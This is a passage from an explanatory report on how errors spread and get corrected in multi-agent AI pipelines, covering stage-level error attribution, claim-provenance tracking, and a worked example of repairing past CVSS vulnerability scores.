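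Barrak counted how often each stage repaired a wrong answer or harmed a right one. He attributed a wrong final answer to the last stage that harmed a right answer, or to the planner if no stage did. Claude repaired 10.01% and harmed 0.25% as executor, and repaired 3.04% and harmed 1.90% as critic. Gemini repaired only 1.27% as executor, but it never followed GPT-4o, the planner with the most errors, so it had fewer mistakes to repair. A company that compares reviewing agents this way should divide each agent's repairs by the number of wrong answers it received.

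Barrak also compared these pipelines with simpler ones that lacked the structured handoff. Accuracy rose most on the programming questions with Claude in all three roles, from 61.42% to 97.64%. On the logic questions, the changes ranged from −0.10 to +3.82 percentage points.

The handoff probably doesn't explain the large gain. As planner, Claude was already right on 96% of the programming questions when it had seen only the question, but it scored 53.54% when it answered the same questions alone in a separate test. The prompt or the way the software read the answers must have differed between the two tests, and either could account for most of the improvement.

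The structured pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model, and median response times rose from about 2 seconds in light settings to between 20 and 25 seconds in heavy ones. Tracing an error to its source this way also requires knowing the correct answer, so in daily operation the vulnerability pipeline could do it only for reports that people have audited.

Sakib and Das (2026) similarly counted changed answers in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and could revise its answer.

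| Questions | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58) | Phi-3 | 60.34% | 93.10% | 20 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity (58) | Gemma-2 | 87.93% | 93.10% | 5 | 2 |
| Networking (98) | Phi-3 | 83.67% | 91.84% | 11 | 3 |
| Networking (98) | Gemma-2 | 90.82% | 89.80% | 5 | 6 |

The exchange helped the weaker model most. Gemma-2's accuracy on networking barely changed, but 11 of its answers switched between right and wrong, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the change. Sakib and Das also propose an alarm that goes off when two models' reasoning differs greatly in meaning. They didn't test it, so we can't tell from this study how many errors it would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

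### The ancestry of a claim

A wrong claim can spread to several messages before anyone notices it. *From Spark to Fire*, which supplied the model of how errors grow in a network, also tests software that tracks where each claim came from. The software splits every message into individual claims and compares each with a graph of those it has already confirmed. It releases claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends contradictory ones back with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either forwards them with a warning or verifies them first.

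The researchers planted false claims in three kinds of task and counted the runs whose final result contained none of them. The share was 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages, 89% with claim tracking in its fastest setting, and 94% in its strictest. The strictest setting took 215 seconds per task, compared with 101 for self-review, and used about four times as many tokens. Results varied widely, and in one combination of software, task and setting, only 20% of runs ended free of the planted claims.

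With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no protection (2.2%). Even with blocking, a false C:H could get through. The claim behind it, that the attacker gains access to secret records, would often count as uncertain because nothing confirmed earlier contradicts it. Only a setting that verifies such claims could stop it.

Claim tracking can also run on old logs, including logs from systems that never used it. An auditor can then see where a false claim entered and which later messages relied on it.

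### Repairing past scores

After the company finds an error, it has to correct the scores already in use. Suppose the agent used the CVSS 3.0 definition of attack complexity for two months and produced 2,400 forms.

1. *Find the affected cases.* The old definition could turn a correct "low" into "high", but not the reverse. A search for AC:H forms with the outdated instructions finds 360.
2. *Sort them by possible effect.* A program recalculates all 360 as if "low" were correct. For example, a flaw that anyone on the internet can use to read secret data, with no other impact, goes from 5.9 to 7.5 and becomes High. If 140 forms would cross the threshold for urgent treatment, people read those reports first.
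3. *Establish the correct labels.* The reviewers find that 50 of the 140 were wrong, and they correct those labels.
4. *Recompute the scores.* The formula produces new scores, and the company stores them next to the old ones with the date and the reason. Overwriting the old scores would make past decisions impossible to explain.
5. *Trace the decisions.* Engineers have already repaired 30 of the 50 flaws. The other 20 move up the queue, and customers who received a notice with the old score get a correction.

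The remaining 220 forms still need review, because their wrong scores could affect a queue sorted strictly by score. The company also has to remove the wrong labels from any worked examples or training data.

Rerunning the same agent doesn't replace the third step. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

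The same mistake can also reappear elsewhere. Wu fixed a missing line in one program, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same defect into eight others. Adding each discovered error to the injection test guards against such repeats. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

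### When the scoring model has learned from the old errors

Correcting the agent can make scores worse if the scoring model was fitted to the agent's mistakes. Sculley and colleagues warned in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that improving one model can harm a system whose other models depend on its output. The CVSS formula avoids this problem because it wasn't fitted to this agent's labels, but a company could run into it after training its own model on those labels to predict which flaws attackers will exploit.

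Suppose such a model uses only attack complexity, and its score is the share of past flaws with the same label that attackers exploited. The agent follows the old definition, so it labels flaws that depend on an unusual setting "high" when "low" is correct. In this invented example, attackers seldom bother with those flaws:

| Flaws | Number | Actually exploited | Old labels | Corrected labels, old model | Corrected labels, refitted model |
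|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard to exploit | 100 | 5% | high: 5% | high: 5% | high: 5% |
| need an unusual setting | 300 | 5% | high: 5% | low: 30% | low: 21.7% |
| all others | 600 | 30% | low: 30% | low: 30% | low: 21.7% |

Of the 1,000 old labels, 300 are wrong, yet every prediction is right. Correcting the labels makes the model predict 275 exploited flaws instead of the true 200. Refitting it brings the total back to 200, but the model now gives the same score to 300 flaws that attackers rarely exploit and 600 that they often do. It loses this distinction because the wrong labels happened to contain information about the unusual setting that the correct labels lack.

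Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement, in which a better first model makes a later one worse even after retraining. They demonstrate it in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. One cause they identify is a mismatch between what the two models need. The later model may also be too simple to use the improved input, or have too few training examples to learn from it.

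People can adapt to an agent's errors in the same way. If engineers raised the threshold for urgent reports from 7.0 to 8.0 because inflated scores had filled the queue, flaws that score 7.5 would no longer be treated as urgent once the agent was corrected.

In the example, the company should correct the wrong labels. It can also add a field that records whether the flaw depends on an unusual setting, and then refit the model using both the corrected labels and the new field. Before switching to the corrected agent, it should run the old and new versions of the whole pipeline on the same audited reports and compare the final scores as well as the labels.
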